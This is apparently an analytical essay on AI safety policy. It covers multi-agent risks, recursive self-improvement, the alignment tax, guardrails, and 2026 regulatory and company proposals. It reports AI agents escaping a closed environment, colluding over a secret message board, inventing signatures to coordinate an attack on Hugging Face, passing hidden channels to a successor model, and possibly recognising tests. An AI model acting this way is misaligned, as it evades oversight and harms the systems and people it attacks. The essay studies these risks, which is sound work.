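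They propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets where agents trade with one another, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would work in a closed environment, and a person would have to approve any action that affected the outside world. The layers, like ten reviewers, work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. The proposal is untested, and the Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to keep agents in a closed environment. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in one, but they got out through a service that OpenAI had provided for their work. Human approval would also bring back the need for hundreds of checkers.

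The agents may be copies of one model, which Tomašev and colleagues consider an advantage because copies will have fewer conflicting aims. But if the aim they share isn't the one their owner wanted, their agreement makes them more dangerous.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals harm one another or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. The paper also identifies seven conditions that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, trouble making commitments that others can trust, agency that emerges only in the group, and new kinds of security weakness.

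The Hugging Face incident was mainly collusion, with some miscoordination when agents spoiled each other's work. Testing one agent alone would be unlikely to reveal either. Developers also can't solve all three problems just by making agents better or worse at cooperating. Agents waste less effort when they can sign messages and trust each other's promises. OpenAI's agents invented signatures and vetoes for this purpose, but these also made it easier for them to organise an attack.

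Keeping agents apart would help more. A company could give each one a separate task, block unapproved messages, and use a different model to monitor them. The company would lose some of the benefit of teamwork (an alignment tax), but people could rely more on the claim that no single agent can outwit everyone.

### Staying near-human

A well-separated team of near-human agents is probably safer than one superintelligent agent, mainly because people have a better chance of recovering from the team's failures. That holds only while the agents remain near-human. Such a team can do AI research, so its owner could use it to build superintelligent successors.

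This work is already under way. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but that is a weaker reason to doubt the growth.

If better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI, progress might keep accelerating without any further help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. They ask whether progress would speed up even if companies added no more researchers or computers. In their basic model, it does if

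*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Each letter is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, which may be small because the easy ideas are found first. *b* is the effect of better algorithms on AI ability, and *c* is the effect of AI ability on the rate of improvement. The total effect is *a* + *bc*. With invented values of 0.6 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.6 for *c*, the total is 0.9, so progress gradually slows. If agents become more useful in research and *c* rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

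To compare this condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, research would become about 4 times as productive at 15 per cent per point, and about 2.4 times at 9 per cent.

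On this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. But the estimate is rough and relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been growing. They also list things that could hold it back, such as too few computers for experiments, too little good data, or agents that lack the judgement to choose promising ideas. The two conference papers that reviewers rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' study suggest that judgement was still a limit in mid-2026. Acceleration could also be confined to narrow skills that help agents improve algorithms, without much effect on the rest of the economy.

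The possibility of an intelligence explosion worries people inside the leading AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue, according to the summary in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that years of advances would happen within months. Some models even give infinite progress in a finite time, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that the model has broken down rather than as a forecast. Their agreement shows that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure how likely the danger is.

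The speed of AI progress also depends on how long each generation takes to build the next. Suppose each generation builds one that is twice as capable. If this always takes six months, ability grows fourfold each year, which is very fast but never infinite. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and an endless series of generations fits into a single year. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become infinite only if the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero. This is difficult because training runs and experiments take a fixed amount of time. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to slow growth eventually, but say that nobody knows when.

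But near-human agents could build a superintelligence without runaway growth. A steady fourfold gain each year would soon take them past the near-human level, and companies also keep adding computers, so progress doesn't depend only on the feedback loop of agents improving agents. Even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that this loop is still too weak to sustain itself, agents will stay near-human only if developers choose to keep them there.

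Developers could do this by limiting the computing power used to train new models, or by barring agents from work that makes AI more capable. The second rule is hard to apply because safety research uses many of the same skills. An agent that can find training data to make another model behave better, as Claude Sonnet 5 did, can also look for data that would make a model more capable. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, since checking it doesn't depend on what the agents say their research is for.

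If near-human agents build their successors, they may pass on their faults. OpenAI trained its research model while earlier agents were using a secret message board, and the model learnt to use improvised channels too. If all the agents on a team miss the same kind of fault, they could build, test and approve a new model that has it.

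## Would developers keep to restricted systems, and could such systems protect against the rest?

A restricted system can work as its designers intended and still fail to protect people. Its developer may loosen the restrictions because an unrestricted agent would earn more, or may keep them while someone else builds an unrestricted agent.

### Why a tool tends to become an agent

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known case that developers won't keep to restricted systems. Like Karnofsky, he uses "tool" to mean a system that leaves people to act on its answers. He thinks agents will replace tools because they save people time and because a system that can act also becomes better at thinking.

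Customers mostly want results, not just answers. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach a destination, and might prefer not to drive at all. Requiring a person to review or act on each answer also slows things down. If a trading program and its human supervisor each take one second over a decision, making the program infinitely fast would only halve the total time. The faster the program gets, the more the firm gains by removing the supervisor.

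She may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings for the programs. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, because it is one of the most effective resources its owner has.

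One reason an agent might think better is that it can choose which data to learn from. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a laboratory can test one dose at a time. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses needs roughly 1,000 results to find the limit to within a milligram. A system that chooses the doses can start at 500, then try 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, so it needs about 10. Gwern cites a theoretical result that, for a simple problem, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

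His larger example is AlphaGo, which first learnt to predict the moves in human games. This made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match a tool where action doesn't help and beat it where action does. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when action helps. The proof doesn't consider what the extra ability costs or whether the agent is safe.

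Much of what he counts as agency is also harmless, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine, how long to compute, and which examples to learn from. A program can do all of that without any goal that outlasts the calculation. The system that tests doses has to be free to choose a dose, but not to rent a laboratory. Developers could therefore get many of the gains in learning without letting the system act in the wider world.

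Language models give some support to both sides. A model gets much of its ability from predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls a measure of how well a model predicts text the closest approximation it has to the model's IQ. But choosing experiments helped the agents in Anthropic's safety study. It didn't help the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, who had no score to guide them, so freedom to experiment seems to make a system more capable only if the system can recognise a good result.

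### Sales without profits

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Software development may help explain the difference. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Presumably somebody still had to decide what to build, test it and find people who wanted it.

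These figures are evidence that agents do not yet give their owners a decisive advantage. They are weaker evidence that the pressure will fade. If people are now the slowest part of releasing a program, a manager's obvious next step is to give those people's work to an agent too. Competition can also force firms to pass the savings on to customers, so a firm may need agents to keep up even if they never raise its profits.

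Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Consumers seem to be adopting agents. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi described in *AI #196* a rapid rise in agentic commerce, where AI agents buy things for people.

### When a reliable tool is the better buy

Drexler expects specialised tools to win in the market despite the benefits of agency, as Gwern acknowledges. Buyers often have good reason to prefer them. In an invented example, an agent saves a company $20 a job compared with a tool and a person who checks its answers. But without the person, 1 job in 1,000 goes badly wrong and does $30,000 of damage, an average of $30 a job. Including the damage, the tool and the checker together cost $10 a job less than the agent.

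The company may still choose the agent if other people bear most of the damage. If the company pays for only a third of it, its expected loss is $10 a job, and the agent looks $10 cheaper. Buyers' caution therefore protects buyers much better than it protects everyone else.

A law that made the company pay for all the damage would change its choice back, but this works only for losses that a company can pay. A firm that risks destroying the world stands to lose no more money than if it risked only bankruptcy.

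### Paying for safety once or every time

The alignment tax adds to the pressure. Carlsmith distinguishes the cost of creating a safe system from the cost of using it, because a high cost of use can quickly destroy the benefits.

The extra cost of creating a safe system can be spread over every later use. If safe training costs an extra $1 billion and people give the system 10 billion jobs, that adds 10 cents to each job. But if safety makes every job take 1,000 times as much computing, a job that used to cost $1 costs $1,000, however many people use the system.

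A slowdown can be worse than a higher price. If an agent thinks 50 times faster than a person, slowing it down 1,000 times would leave it thinking at a twentieth of human speed. A cure that needs three years of human thinking would take the slowed agent 60 years. The agent would be perfectly safe, but patients would get the cure sooner from human researchers. Running more copies would speed up only the parts of the work that can be done in parallel.

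If the tax is purely financial, waiting reduces it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, and at that rate a thousandfold tax would disappear in five years. Medicine could perhaps wait that long, but safety research probably couldn't, because rivals would use the same fall in costs to build something more capable.

Developers might avoid most of the tax by paying it only where the danger is. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If a share *f* of the work costs *k* times as much as usual, the total cost rises to

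1 − *f* + *fk*

times what it was. With a safe system that costs 100 times as much, on 1 per cent of the work, the total roughly doubles. With one that costs 1,000 times as much, it rises about elevenfold.

It is hard to identify the dangerous 1 per cent beforehand. Hacking a practice program in a sealed environment looked like a routine test until OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The proposal seems most useful for jobs that are obviously dangerous from the start, such as designing viruses or training a new frontier model.

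The tax will also change as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* contrasts problems that can be solved permanently with little spending, such as errors in a noisy signal, with dangers that need more investment as a technology grows more powerful. Its author expects the required spending on AI safety to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, near-human agents would need relatively little spending to make safe, but developers would be most tempted to skimp just after moving beyond them.

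Carlsmith thinks safety measures can place some burden on developers, as long as it is small enough, given the actual competition, that no loss of control results. Almost every developer has reason to avoid losing control, so careful companies can also reduce the burden for others by sharing their methods and their evidence of danger.

### Defending against other people's agents

If careful developers keep to restricted systems and a reckless one does not, a predictor could warn them that a planned training run was likely to produce a dangerous agent, without acting itself. But a warning helps only if somebody responds. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool had flagged it.

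Narrow systems are also well suited to finding flaws in software. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Defenders who get such a system first have a head start but still have to be very thorough. If they fix 99 per cent of 1,000 flaws, 10 remain, and an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of finding each one has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one.

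Installing the repairs takes longer than finding the flaws, and haste can do damage. In November 2026, companies blamed some computer failures on the rush to install repairs, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Two weeks later, the US government and eight large companies urged a rapid move to new encryption methods, according to *AI #197*. An AI might find a weakness in a day, but banks, phone makers and power stations can take years to replace their encryption.

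Guardrails that screen agents' actions become harder to run as the number of actions grows. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and 10 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of the others will usually catch all 10, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. A small staff can check those. If the agents took a thousand times as many actions, there would be about a million false alarms a day, too many for a small staff to check.

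A reckless developer won't install a guardrail, but defenders could install them at the businesses an escaped agent would need to deal with, such as banks, companies that rent out computers, and laboratories that make DNA to order. The agent would then have to get past many separate guardrails, although a weakness they all shared could let it past every one.

Restricted systems may be best suited to verifying agreements. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A narrow system could compare the training runs a company declares with its data centres' electricity use and the records from its chips. The system wouldn't need to be fast, and inspectors could decide what to do about any discrepancy.

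Stopping an attack that has already begun is much harder without fast, autonomous systems. OpenAI's agents needed only hours to take control of parts of Hugging Face. If an attacker acts once a second and a defender waits 10 minutes for a person's approval, the attacker takes 600 actions before the defender responds.

Some fast defences can still be simple. A program with fixed rules can disconnect a server or freeze a bank transfer within a second, and a person can reverse the decision later. But to track an agent that has copied itself to computers around the world, a defender has to plan, adapt to an intelligent opponent and act on machines that belong to other people. A system that could do this well would have most of the properties the restrictions were supposed to remove.

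Even the best defensive system may arrive too late or control too few resources. Carlsmith makes this point about a developer who has built a safe superintelligence, and it applies even more strongly to one who has stopped short of it. Restricted systems can give us more time and make an attack harder, but they probably can't protect the world indefinitely if unrestricted agents keep improving. This is why many people want to prevent others from building such agents.

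### Where to draw the line

Michael Cohen, who helped devise the agent in a sealed room, wrote *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) with Bengio, Russell and others. The paper proposes a ban aimed at agents that plan over long periods, especially those trained by reinforcement learning. A capable enough agent of this kind may learn that the surest way to keep receiving reward is to take control of its source and stop people from interfering.

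Cohen and his co-authors argue that testing can't settle whether a capable long-term planning agent is safe, because the agent may recognize a harmless test as a test, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to take control would be dangerous. They would therefore forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of ability, and have governments control the resources needed to make them.

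Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the best people. A system that lacks one of these can still be a very powerful tool.

Aguirre proposes four measures. Companies would report how much computing they use to train and run AI. Laws and security features built into the chips would cap both amounts, limiting how capable a system could become and how fast it could run. Developers who combined all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Regulators would demand stronger evidence of safety for more dangerous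 systems. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute and published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the ban.

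The next table applies the definitions in these proposals to the four routes.

| System | *Regulating advanced artificial agents* | Aguirre | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman predictor | Allowed | Allowed within the caps on computing | Unclear if it is good at everything |
| Superhuman narrow system | Allowed unless it plans far ahead | Allowed | Allowed |
| Superhuman general agent with a short horizon | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
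| Large team of near-human agents | Forbidden above a certain ability | Forbidden if they match the best people | Allowed until the team counts as superintelligent |

The disagreements in the table show how much depends on definitions. A customer who buys a predictor can also turn it into an agent by putting it in a scaffold, and the seller will never have submitted that agent for approval. A law about models would not cover this, and enforcing a law about their use would require monitoring every customer.

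The ban could prevent the scientific agreement that the statement requires, because researchers may need evidence from a superintelligence to agree that one is safe, and the ban would stop them from getting it. Work on weaker systems could narrow the disagreement but might never end it.

Enforcement gets harder with time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of AI jobs falls fourfold a year. If the computing needed to train a system of a given ability falls at the same rate, then after three years a fixed cap will permit a system that would once have needed 64 times the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, with each reduction affecting more ordinary businesses, and they would need other countries to do the same. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear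 treaties.

Opponents also point to lost benefits. Aguirre replies on his essay's website, Keep The Future Human, that tools could yield almost everything humanity wants from AI and would still support an enormous industry. This seems roughly right for medicine, but less true of the transition benefits. Those are valuable mainly because superintelligence may be coming soon, so they would be less urgent if a ban held, but even more urgent if only careful developers obeyed it.

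### What companies did in 2026

The leading companies held back in 2026, though never for long. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them.

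In September, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other developers, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies and cooperation with China on safety, and he wanted industry and democratic governments to regulate the pace together. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the essay.

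OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic and Google had new models too.

The US government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks.

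Amodei asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles for a law covering only the most advanced developers. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would have access similar to employees'. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. Regulators could also stop a company from passing certain levels of ability until its safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this method to caps on computing, but he didn't propose specific levels.

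The waiting period would slow a fast feedback loop far more than a slow one, assuming that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and that the wait simply adds to the time each generation takes.

| Time to build a generation | Yearly gain without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 3.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | About 300 times | About 8 times |

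The real effect would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. Amodei would exempt safety work, which would give safety researchers a head start with each new model. But regulators would have to distinguish that research from work that makes AI more capable.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the delay.

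OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence can be, and to raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. Of the companies' ideas, this is the closest to the near-human route, though it would allow AI well above the human level.

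Such a limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other tests. If a model gives probability *p*₁ to the first word of a text, *p*₂ to the second and so on, its perplexity over *N* words is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*N*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. The measure is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how a model's overall ability compares with people's. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, although the models were much worse at most other things. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning or a scaffold.

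The companies proposing these limits have a financial interest in them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the news of Amodei's second essay, which came 11 days after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

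None of these plans would confine developers to predictors, narrow systems or short-sighted agents. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing the development of AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes people can build it safely. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race too.

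Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than the companies. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would let development resume once scientists and the public were satisfied.
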